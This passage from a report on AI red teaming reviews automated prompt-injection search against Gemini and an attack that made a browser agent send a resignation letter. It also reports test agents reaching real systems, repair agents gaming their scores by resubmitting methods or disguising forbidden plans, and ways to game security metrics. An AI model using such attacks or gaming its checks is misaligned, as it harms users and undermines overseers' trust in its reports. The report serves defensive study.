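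The limits also have to be clear to the model. Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, and in one case an imaginary target had the same name as a real website. Claude may have concluded that the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies even if someone has left a connection open.

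An instruction isn't enough by itself, so Anthropic wants testers to check the isolation before every evaluation. It suggests having the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment. During the real test, a monitor should stop any run that goes beyond the permitted targets. The person who approved the limits should also be able to stop the whole test without the agreement of the people who need its results.

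### Outside testers and bug bounties

Outsiders can find weaknesses that a company's own staff overlook or don't have the expertise to test for. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) says that government institutes in the US and UK have unique knowledge of national security risks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the same two institutes with materially improving the security of the company's systems. Microsoft has also formed a group of outside red teams with 18 universities on six continents to learn more about the most important risks, according to its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026).

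These testers often get early versions of a model or versions with fewer safeguards. This access helps them find serious problems, but it also means the developer has to consider the testers' own security. Anthropic now expects them to follow the same isolation and monitoring rules as its own staff.

A bug bounty pays members of the public for reporting valid weaknesses. Bounty hunters usually see only what a customer sees, so they are more useful for finding out what a stranger could do to a released product than for testing a model before release. The company also needs people to sort the reports. Microsoft's security response centre processed more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, though that number doesn't show how many were valid or how many concerned AI. A company without time to investigate reports should probably start with a reporting address before offering money.

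Sometimes the outsider is a victim, as Hugging Face was. It announced the break-in to its systems on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to connect its own agents with the attack. The companies confirmed the link by comparing stolen passwords and other traces. A developer therefore needs a contact whom other companies can reach quickly and who has access to the test records.

### Combining roles in a small company

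A company with a founder and two engineers can't copy Microsoft's structure, but it can stop one person from fixing, testing and accepting the same weakness. If one engineer changes the email assistant's permissions, the other can rerun the attack and try to get around the change. The founder can then review the results and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If the founder has promised customers a release date, an outside adviser should review the results before the founder decides.

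The second engineer doesn't need to be a machine learning researcher. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that handwritten prompts and other simple methods often work as well as attacks that require calculations inside the model. Microsoft gives away RAMPART and PyRIT, its tool for automating attacks. A small company can start with a few attacks on the actions that would do the most harm, then add each successful one to the tests it runs before a release.

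NVIDIA's exercises are another easy way to start. In one, the team imagines that someone has changed files in a public storage folder that holds the company's models, then works out who is responsible for the models and whether that person would notice the change. Three people could discuss this over lunch. If none of them knows the answer, they have found a problem to fix before running any attacks.

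Small companies often use a supplier's model and can't retrain it. They can still limit which files and tools it can access, and report any weaknesses they find in the model to the supplier. For a product that handles medical records or payments, they should also consider paying an outsider to test it before release, since two colleagues who designed the product together may have made the same mistake.

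## What changes when software does the attacking and fixing?

Google DeepMind's staff found their first successful prompt injections against Gemini by hand. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that they couldn't keep testing that way because the model's answers varied from run to run and new versions arrived quickly. Several companies now use software for much of the attacking, and some use it for repairs too. For the email assistant, one program could write hidden instructions overnight, try each of them and count the stolen invoices. Another could then retrain the model on the attacks that worked.

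The full loop has six steps:

| Step | What the software does | Whose work it replaces | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Writes attacks and rewords the promising ones | Red team members who write prompts | Which harms matter and what the attacker may know |
| Run | Tries each attack on a copy of the system and records the result | Testers who enter prompts and keep logs | The limits of the test and who can stop it |
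| Score | Checks whether the attack reached its goal | Testers who read the answers | What counts as success and how many scores to check by hand |
| Group | Puts attacks with the same cause together | Whoever sorts the findings | Severity and what to fix first |
| Change | Retrains the model or adjusts the system around it | Engineers who write examples and try out fixes | How much ordinary performance to give up, or whether to remove the feature |
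| Test again | Reruns old attacks and looks for new ones | The red team's retest | Whether to accept the remaining risk and release |

MITRE's emulation playbooks mostly help with the second step, since they replay known attacks. The programs in this section also search for new attacks, as rainbow teaming does. None of the companies describes all six steps in detail, and they say the least about grouping.

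### Searching for attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind ran the attack programs described earlier on made-up conversations that each contain a private detail. A real attacker wouldn't know what a conversation contains, so one planted instruction has to work on many of them. Each program looks for the instruction x with the highest average score

(A₁(x) + A₂(x) + … + A_N(x)) / N

where Aᵢ(x) is 1 if Gemini passes the right detail to the attacker in conversation i, and 0 if it doesn't. At each step, the program tries an instruction on 25 to 50 conversations. The success rates for Gemini 2.0 come from 500 conversations that the program hadn't used in its search.

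A score of 0 or 1 gives the program little guidance because a near miss counts the same as a useless attempt. Two of the programs therefore score each attempt by the probability that Gemini assigns to the harmful action. A third has access only to Gemini's output, and counts how many edits would turn it into the command the attacker wants. Google DeepMind had first tried asking a language model to rate the attempts, but the model had trouble ranking them. Gemini often prepared the right email but left the word "PLACEHOLDER" where the private detail belonged, and it wasn't clear whether such an attack was worth developing.

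*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes TrajRed, a program that gives partial credit in another way. It counts the steps an agent takes towards the attacker's goal, even if the agent stops before reaching it. In simulated tasks on the workplace messaging service Slack, TrajRed's attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best rival program.

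Google DeepMind's fourth program rewrites successful attacks into thousands of variants, mainly as training data. The company also generated the safe responses for Gemini to learn from automatically, so nobody had to write thousands of them by hand. It added the warning described earlier to the prompt, kept the responses in which the attack failed, and had another model discard any that still followed the planted instruction.

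In the calendar test, the strongest attack on the retrained Gemini 2.5 succeeded 94.6% of the time. It was no harder to find than before, as the program needed 2,160 queries to find its best instruction, compared with 4,320 for Gemini 2.0. Google DeepMind was testing its own model, without the public product's extra safeguards, but its willingness to publish such a bad result makes the rest of the account more believable.

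### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI trained a language model to attack its own browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, gets a reward if it works, and becomes more likely to do similar things. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the browser agent would respond. The attacker then revises its draft. The record includes reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to customers, and OpenAI hopes this advantage will help its attacker find weaknesses before outsiders do.

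In one attack, the model put an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI says the model can steer the agent through harmful tasks with tens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports.

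OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that still work. By 22 December 2025, it had released one retrained version to all Atlas users. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and can add methods it sees real attackers using.

OpenAI's account of its own product gives no attack success rates from before or after the retraining, so readers can't tell how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI also doesn't report how many attacks the model found or whether the agent got worse at ordinary tasks. The company still advises people to keep the agent logged out of websites when the task doesn't require an account, which limits the damage even if the training fails.

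### Dreadnode's three-hour test

Dreadnode, an American security company, offers an agent that runs red-team tests from instructions in plain English. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a catalogue of more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of altering a request and 130 scorers. The alterations include translating the request, encoding it and wrapping it in role play. The catalogue lists general methods, unlike a red team's attack catalogue, which records attacks that worked against a particular system.

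Each finding contains the attack and the response, a score from 0 to 1, a severity, the method used, tags for ATLAS and other frameworks, and a link to the whole conversation. The severity depends on the score and the type of harm, so harmful content with a score of 0.9 or more is rated critical, while biased content with the same score is rated high. This rule is quick to apply, but it doesn't account for who uses the model or what the surrounding software can do, so a reviewer has to correct the severity where those things matter.

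In the company's case study, the agent tested Llama Scout, one of Meta's Llama 4 models, for harmful content and bias. It pursued 68 goals with three attack methods, either leaving the request unchanged or altering it in one of four ways. In about three hours, it carried out 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 attempts, without anyone writing code.

Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85%, but the same table lists only 401 full successes, or 59.5% of the attacks, along with 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. They don't explain the difference. Dividing the 573 findings by the 674 attacks gives 85%. Of those findings, 152 are low severity, exactly the number left after subtracting the 421 full and partial successes. So the 85% seems to include 152 attacks that the table also counts as refusals.

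Dreadnode was testing another company's model, but it used its own tool, so it had an interest in a high success rate and a short test. The claim in the paper's subtitle, *From Weeks to Hours*, is also hard to check because no human team did the same job for comparison. There is some evidence that automation helps. In an earlier study of 214,271 attack attempts on 30 challenges, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Dheekonda and colleagues cite that study, which two of them co-wrote.

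The case study ends with the findings. It includes no repair or retest, although Dreadnode's customers can export successful attacks as training data.

### Sorting hundreds of findings

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of the 573 findings from the three-hour test, the review takes about 48 hours, which is more than a working week. Many of the findings are probably near-duplicates, since the 68 goals produced more than eight findings each on average. Requests that the agent left unaltered succeeded 80% of the time, apparently by the same generous measure, while encoded ones succeeded 75% of the time. For many goals, the alteration probably made little difference, and several findings describe the same weakness.

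Dreadnode's charts sort results by attack method, alteration and type of harm, but Dheekonda and colleagues describe no step that merges findings with the same cause. A program can easily group attacks by their wording, but this isn't a very reliable way to find those with the same cause. For example, two completely different emails may both work because the assistant can send mail without asking, and if only one of two nearly identical emails gets past a filter, they may need separate fixes.

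It is better to apply a fix and rerun all the attacks. Those that no longer work can be recorded as one finding until a later attack shows that they need different fixes. The variants are still useful for training and regression tests.

### Repairing ten alignment failures

The most detailed study of automated repair is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which was done at Anthropic. It covers ten alignment failures (ways a model behaves that its developers don't want) in small open models, rather than security findings in a particular product. Two of the ten, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and prompt injection, overlap with security. The others include deception, social bias and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. An earlier, smaller study, *A3* (Zhang,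 Sleight and Benton, March 2026), described an agent that reduced alignment failures with little human help.

For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method, wrote a short description of it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program tested the result on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and posted the scores where the other agents could see them. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

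The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original result and a perfect one that the training closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model resisted 60% of attacks before training and 90% afterwards, training closed (0.90 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 75%, of the gap to resisting every attack. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these results across benchmarks. Because a geometric mean multiplies the results together, a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall.

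According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. This comparison favours the agents because it sets their best methods against the average of six human proposals. Anthropic says that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best of those proposals.

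Chen and colleagues caution against treating the result as a direct comparison. The agents could see their scores and improve their methods, while the humans had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50%, and measurement errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would score about 63% by luck alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

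The repairs also lowered scores on a test of following instructions, although Anthropic's summary says that Claude improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". An appendix to the paper shows that scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the repairs for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The automatic check let these methods through because it could detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. The prompt-injection repair may have lowered scores because a model trained to ignore planted instructions also ignores some of the user's.

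In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The winning method used about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training. That is a big claim, because the test covered only ten failures and the normal training has to address many others.

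An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which fits the evidence better.

### When the scorer is wrong

Scoring errors do more harm in an automated loop than in a single test because the next steps build on them. If the scorer mistakes a harmless answer for a successful attack, the attack program keeps refining an attack that didn't work, and the repair may teach the model to refuse harmless requests. If it misses a real success, nobody tries to fix the weakness.

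Dheekonda and colleagues warn that language models used as judges can exaggerate, for example by counting a partial answer with safety warnings as a full success. Their platform lets reviewers correct a finding and then recalculates the totals.

Small judging errors also add up over many attempts. Dreadnode's attacks averaged about 11 attempts each. If a judge wrongly marked 3% of failed attempts as successful, and its errors were independent, an attack that failed 11 times would have a 28% chance (1 − 0.97¹¹) of being marked successful at least once.

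Google DeepMind avoided most of this problem by having a program check whether Gemini had called the right tool with the right private detail, much like the invoice check for the email assistant. No simple program can decide whether medical advice is dangerous, though, so a team testing for that needs people to check a random sample of the scores. The sample should include attacks scored as failures, because reviewing only those scored as successes won't reveal the ones the judge missed.

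Even an accurate score can mislead. Zhu and Yang point out that a weak agent may look safe because it can't complete the steps of an attack. Replacing it with a more capable one may increase the risk even though the defences haven't changed.

An agent that makes repairs can also exploit the scoring. Chen and colleagues had Claude review 1,601 repair attempts, and it identified cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it approved. The researchers excluded all 39 attempts, but Claude may have missed other cases.

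The study had some good protections. The operating system prevented the agents from reading the held-out tests, and any change to approved code required a new approval. Each agent also had to write its description before it saw the results, much as GitLab's purple teams record their expectations before an attack.

### One model in several roles

Dreadnode used the same model, Kimi K2, to attack Llama Scout and to judge its answers. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the repairs, approved the code and looked for cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted as both tester and judge in a final set of simulated conversations. Reusing models this way saves work, but related models may share weaknesses. Gekker and colleagues gave the same warning about using one agent to check another. A model that doesn't recognise a kind of attack may not try it, train another model to resist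 it or notice when it succeeds.

A company can reduce this risk by using a model from another developer for the final test and, where possible, an ordinary program for scoring. A person should also read some of the conversations, including some that the judge rated safe.

A defence can also fit one attack program too closely. Zhu and Yang's TrajGuard steps in when an agent's actions start to resemble attacks that TrajRed found earlier. It cut TrajRed's success rate to 0.0%, but that is an easy test because TrajGuard is based on TrajRed's attacks. The near-zero rates against other attack methods are better evidence, and retesting with attacks adapted to TrajGuard would give stronger evidence still. Google DeepMind's reuse of its attack programs, mentioned earlier, raises the same concern.

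Chen and colleagues found that repairs developed on a single benchmark didn't generalise. A team should therefore use several attack programs to develop a repair and reserve at least one other for the retest. It also needs to replace the reserved program from time to time, because repeatedly choosing whichever repair does best against that program gradually makes it part of the repair process.

Automation can also produce mistakes that neither people nor software notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research may look convincing but contain systematic errors, and leave developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. The danger is greatest where results are hard to check, which is one reason Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks. Before using a benchmark, they inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses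 by hand to confirm it measured the right behaviour. A company that wants to automate repairs to its own product would first have to build similar tests, and somebody who knows the product should check them in the same way.

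## Does dividing the work by colour improve security?

No published study appears to compare machine learning teams divided by colour with teams organised another way. Kalin and colleagues ran no experiments, and none of the company accounts described earlier compares its arrangement with another. The evidence is indirect and mostly concerns ordinary software. It gives some support to combining builders' and attackers' knowledge, but none of it tests all six colours together.

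### Do builders make better attackers?

The best figures come from three programming contests held in 2015 and 2016, with 156 teams in all, described in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019). Teams first had about two weeks to write a program to a set specification, such as one for a cash machine and a bank that exchange messages securely. They then looked for faults in one another's programs, with access to the source code. Finally, each team repaired the faults found in its own program.

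Teams that had built a working program found significantly more security bugs in other teams' programs, which fits the idea behind the orange team. But *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, reports that only 15 of the 108 teams in the breaking phase had not qualified as builders. Twelve of those 15 had tried to build a program and failed to qualify, so the result may only mean that better programmers find more bugs.

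Each extra team member was associated with about one more security bug found. Larger teams also have more working hours, so this doesn't show that they are more efficient.

Programs written in C or C++ were 11 times as likely to have a reported security bug as programs in languages with stricter automatic checks. Teams chose their own languages, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the teams. But builders choose the language before anyone attacks the program, which supports Wright's complaint that red and blue teams leave out the people with the most influence over the product.

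### Reports from security teams

Microsoft's *MORSE security team takes proactive approach to finding bugs* describes a unit of more than 60 people who work on operating system code in red, blue and green teams. The green team uses what the other two learn to fix widespread problems, much as Kalin and colleagues proposed for models.

Before one release, the unit reviewed an update to Microsoft's version of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The unit found and fixed a flaw that would have let attackers run code on users' machines, but an ordinary red team could have found the flaw too. Microsoft gives no figures for how many flaws the unit finds or how it compares with what came before.

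Smith, Theisen and Barik (2020) interviewed 17 people from five Microsoft red teams for *A Case Study of Software Security Red Teams at Microsoft* and concluded that the teams had a substantial impact on the company's security practices. The interviewees were describing their own work, though, and product teams might have assessed that impact differently.

Purple teaming is popular with people who have tried it. Orchilles and Piazza, who have built red teams inside organisations, say that all of those teams moved fairly quickly from secret attacks to purple exercises, and suggest that a new programme might do better to start with purple. In March, Security Risk Advisors (2026) announced a report based on more than 160 purple exercises and 8,300 tests of attack techniques. Those figures measure the amount of testing. To learn whether it helped, someone would have to test the same organisations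 again with techniques they hadn't practised against.

Another arrangement puts security specialists inside software teams. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) collects advice on this, much of it from webinars for practitioners. It also recommends "security champions", developers who pay special attention to security and pass on what they learn. This is orange and green work without a separate team. The advice is plausible, but it consists of practitioners' recommendations rather than measured results.

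Older interviews help explain why people thought machine learning needed colour teams. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) spoke to 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that most of the machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. The sample included no start-ups, and 22 of the organisations were in fields such as finance and healthcare, where organisations take security seriously, so these skills may have been even scarcer elsewhere.

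A 2021 study of 72 participants by Boenisch and colleagues, which the same paper summarises, found that machine learning practitioners knew little about security and privacy threats because their employers put functionality first. Both studies predate ChatGPT and the spread of prompt injection. They identify a shortage of skills that an orange team might reduce, but neither tests whether it would.

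### Stages missing from two literatures

AI red teams and conventional ("cyber") red teams have largely developed apart. Sinha and colleagues compared the stages of an attack exercise that appear in 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams:

| Stage | What the team does | AI papers | Cyber papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-engagement | Agrees the goals, limits and rules | None | Reported |
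| Scanning | Looks for systems it can reach | None | Reported |
| Vulnerability analysis | Works out which weaknesses could be useful | None | Reported |
| Cyber exploitation | Attacks the ordinary software | None | Reported |
| AI exploitation | Attacks the model | All | None |

An AI red team that followed the literature on AI red teaming would test whether the email assistant obeys a hidden instruction, but might never check whether a stranger can log in to the server that stores the mail. A cyber red team might check the server but not test the assistant.

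The last row is not very surprising, because a paper hardly counts as AI red teaming unless somebody attacks a model. The four blanks in the AI column are more informative, but they reflect only what people wrote up, not everything they did. Microsoft's AI Red Team, for example, chooses the harms it cares about before it begins, which is part of pre-engagement, and has exploited an ordinary software flaw in a video program. Six of the seven authors also worked on the review that supplied the figures, so the comparison isn't independent of the argument they build on it.

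Mistakes at the pre-engagement stage can be costly, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents described earlier.

### Should AI and cyber red teams merge?

Sinha and colleagues think AI red teaming should become a speciality within cyber red teaming, mainly because attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether or not it goes through the model. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that summarises documents and a program that sends email may each work as intended, but connecting them could let a stranger steal invoices. Conversely, good controls can make a system secure even if its model is insecure.

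Sinha and colleagues also argue that cyber teams already have things AI teams would otherwise have to invent, including written rules of engagement, procedures for reporting flaws to the companies affected, and well-maintained collections of tools such as Kali Linux and Metasploit. Much AI red-teaming software is research code that nobody maintains. AI companies' terms of use often fail to protect outsiders who test models in good faith, whereas a cyber red team's agreement with its client normally gives it legal protection. Sinha and colleagues point out that cyber red teaming expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected household devices, and they expect it to expand to cover AI.

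*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reaches a similar conclusion about staffing and recommends teams with several kinds of expertise.

Critics think a structure taken from cybersecurity does not suit AI. Some want separate centres for reporting AI flaws, and separate bug bounties with their own rules. Sinha and colleagues also report the argument that such a structure could hold the field back while it is changing quickly, citing Peterson's *AI Red Teaming* (2025). Peterson is a marketing manager at TrojAI, an AI security company, so she has an interest in presenting AI security as a separate market. Bajema, who has no AI security product to sell, argues in *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI* (2024) that the most advanced models need a range of strategies, not just one recycled from cybersecurity.

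Another criticism is that much "AI red teaming" isn't red teaming in the security sense. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some experts consider trying out prompts closer to stress-testing software. The usual focus on prompts also leaves out models that don't take written instructions, such as the vehicle classifier.

Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities of AI don't differ in kind from those of ordinary software, even if AI itself does, and that anyone imitating an attacker has to consider the whole system. This is a good answer for the email assistant, but a weaker one where there is no attacker, as when a distressed person gets bad advice from a chatbot. The best tester for that may be a psychologist with no hacking experience. Sinha and colleagues partly concede this by recommending that psychologists,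 sociologists, chemists or virologists be consulted for such risks.

The two sides are also arguing about different things, one about testing and the other about reporting. A company can have one team test its whole product and still report a flaw in the model to a specialist AI centre. For most products, joint testing seems better, because the same attack uses both the hidden instruction and the permission to send mail. Whether the reporting centres should merge depends more on who can handle weaknesses that nobody can patch.

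### Finding faults faster than anyone fixes them

A good red team can find flaws faster than other people can fix them, especially if it has attack software that runs overnight. Suppose the red team reports 12 flaws a week, and the people making repairs can fix and verify eight. The backlog grows by four a week, or about 200 a year, and hiring another attacker makes it grow faster.

In a 2020 follow-up audit, the US Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) recommended that US Southern Command rank the risk of every unresolved red-team finding and act immediately on the serious ones. It also recommended that the command approve a plan with milestones for any findings it couldn't fix at once. The public record of the audit lists four recommendations as open.

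Testing late makes the backlog worse. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or close to red teaming for generative AI. Eleven described red teaming that began only after the software was complete, and four described testing that sometimes started just before release. In one test of weather-forecasting software, the red team got into the system behind the model and paused its sensors. The defenders could not repair the weakness, which came from the system's architecture.

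Real attackers may find any weaknesses the red team doesn't, so looking for fewer isn't a solution to a long backlog. The team can instead move some red team members to retesting, or make one change that stops a whole group of attacks, as the confirmation step does. Dividing the work by colour helps with a backlog only if a manager can move people between colours. If the red team has to meet a target for new findings, its members have little reason to help with repairs.

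### Can a mixed team stay independent?

Some people think a red team should take no part in repairs. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) proposes a way of testing company strategies in which the red team would not advise on implementation. The red team would present its findings directly to a committee of the board, and managers would respond separately.

Interviews by Ren and colleagues show why someone would want such a rule. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. In another project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. One interviewee said that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults along the same lines and became less creative.

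This seems to conflict with the contest, where contestants with experience as builders tended to find more bugs. But they had built their own version of the program before attacking their rivals' versions, so they understood the task and didn't have to please the people whose work they were attacking. A company can get some of the same benefit by borrowing attackers from another project. They could attack once before the builders brief them, to avoid adopting the builders' assumptions, and again afterwards, to use what the builders know.

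In machine learning, banning the red team from all repair work would waste a lot of knowledge, since the person who found an attack may have the best idea of why it works. It is enough to keep anyone who helped design a fix out of its final retest, as long as the red team can report to someone with no stake in the release date. Without that, even a red team that is separate on the organisation chart can be pressured to let the defence win.

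### Handoffs and small teams

Each additional team can add a delay. If a company treated the six colours as separate teams, a finding might go from red to blue, then to purple, green and yellow, and back to red for the retest. With a wait of two working days at each of the five handoffs, the finding would spend two weeks in queues, even if the repair took only an afternoon.

Dividing the work by colour can make it unclear who is responsible for security, so each finding needs a named owner, however the teams are organised. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* reports that developers may be unwilling to take ownership of security, and that it is often unclear who does own it. Some of the practitioners it covers suggest cross-disciplinary teams as the remedy. Purple and green teams are cross-disciplinary, so they could reduce the problem if people from two colours work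 together, or make it worse if the mixed colour becomes another department.

Most small companies can't staff six separate teams. Even some larger organisations described by Ren and colleagues didn't separate red and blue teams, and had the same people simulate attacks, write up the results and recommend fixes. One red team consisted of four part-time interns and would have gained little from being divided by colour.

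A company with only a few engineers can treat the colours as a list of duties and make one developer its security champion, as long as nobody assesses their own fixes.

### Closing entries without reducing risk

Managers like to count the fixes recorded in a remediation log, but that count can be a poor measure of how much risk the team has removed. Suppose a log has 20 findings. Left unfixed, 19 of them would each cost the company an average of $100 a month, and the last would cost an average of $50,000 a month. A team that fixes the 19 has closed 95% of the entries but removed less than 4% of the expected loss.

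Something similar happened to testers in the study by Ren and colleagues. One checked whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four or five thousand restricted terms. Another worked at a social media company where four people each monitored a different list of keywords and discussed only those lists. Testers could complete the lists and still miss most of what might hurt a user. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company didn't want to be the worst in its industry for AI safety, but would aim for second worst because regulators were unlikely to notice.

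A team can keep a log without rewarding closures. For example, a manager can ask about the most serious open finding before asking how many entries the team has closed. But any number that affects somebody's bonus will eventually attract attempts to improve it without improving the product, including the four in the next table.

### Four measures and how to game them

These measures could help to compare a colour-divided team with another arrangement:

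| Measure | Definition | How to game it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to a verified fix | Days from the red team's report until the fix passes an adaptive retest | Leave out hard findings, or retest gently | Count open and accepted findings as unfixed |
| Share of findings reopened | Verified findings that reopen within six months, divided by all verified findings | Stop retesting, or log a returning attack as new | Retest every finding on a set date |
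| Success rate under adaptive retest | Share of attempts that succeed when the attackers know about the fix | Use weak attackers, or make the system refuse ordinary requests | Use the same outside attackers for both arrangements, and test ordinary tasks |
| Cost in staff time | Hours that everyone spends on finding, fixing and retesting | Move work to people who don't record their hours | Include builders, managers and contractors |

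It is easy to accidentally understate the median time to a verified fix by leaving out findings that are still open. For example, a red team might report ten findings on the same day. Sixty days later, it has verified fixes for six of them, after 3, 5, 8, 10, 14 and 20 days, and four are still open. The median for the six is 9 days, but counting the four open findings as "more than 60 days" raises it to 17. If six of the ten were still open, the median could only be reported as more than 60 days.

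A team can lower its reopening rate by retesting fewer fixes. Suppose one team retests all 50 of its verified fixes and reopens ten, while another retests five of its 50 and reopens two. Their reopening rates are 20% and 4%, so the second team looks much better, even though 40% of the fixes it retested had failed. One manager in the study by Ren and colleagues told testers to avoid attacks that were already documented online, because engineers would have fixed them. A team that assumes this will rarely reopen a fix.

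Outside attackers, rather than an arrangement's own red team, should measure its adaptive success rate. If one company has skilled attackers and another has beginners, the first can report a higher success rate even if its product is safer. The outside attackers should get the same number of hours and the same description of the fix for each arrangement they test.

Staff time means little without the other results, because a team that did nothing would use the least. It is better to compare the hours spent on findings of similar severity than to divide total hours by verified fixes, because a team can lower that average by choosing trivial fixes. Computing costs belong in a separate column, or a team could replace people with an expensive attack program and appear to have saved money.

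Parker and colleagues had to stop contestants from gaming their scores. Breakers could submit only a limited number of test cases against each program. They lost the extra points if several of their cases exposed the same fault, and shared the points if other teams had also found it. Builders had an incentive to claim that one repair fixed many faults, so the organisers checked that each repair corrected only one. Software handled most of the first contest's 20,000 test cases, but people had to judge a few hundred repairs.

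To compare arrangements fairly, a company could take 20 similar projects and randomly choose ten to use colour teams. Otherwise, it might assign colour teams to its keenest managers and mistake the effect of good management for the effect of the teams. Even 20 projects would be enough to detect only a large effect. If the average time to a verified fix varied between projects with a standard deviation of 15 days, a difference of less than about two weeks between the groups could easily be due to chance.
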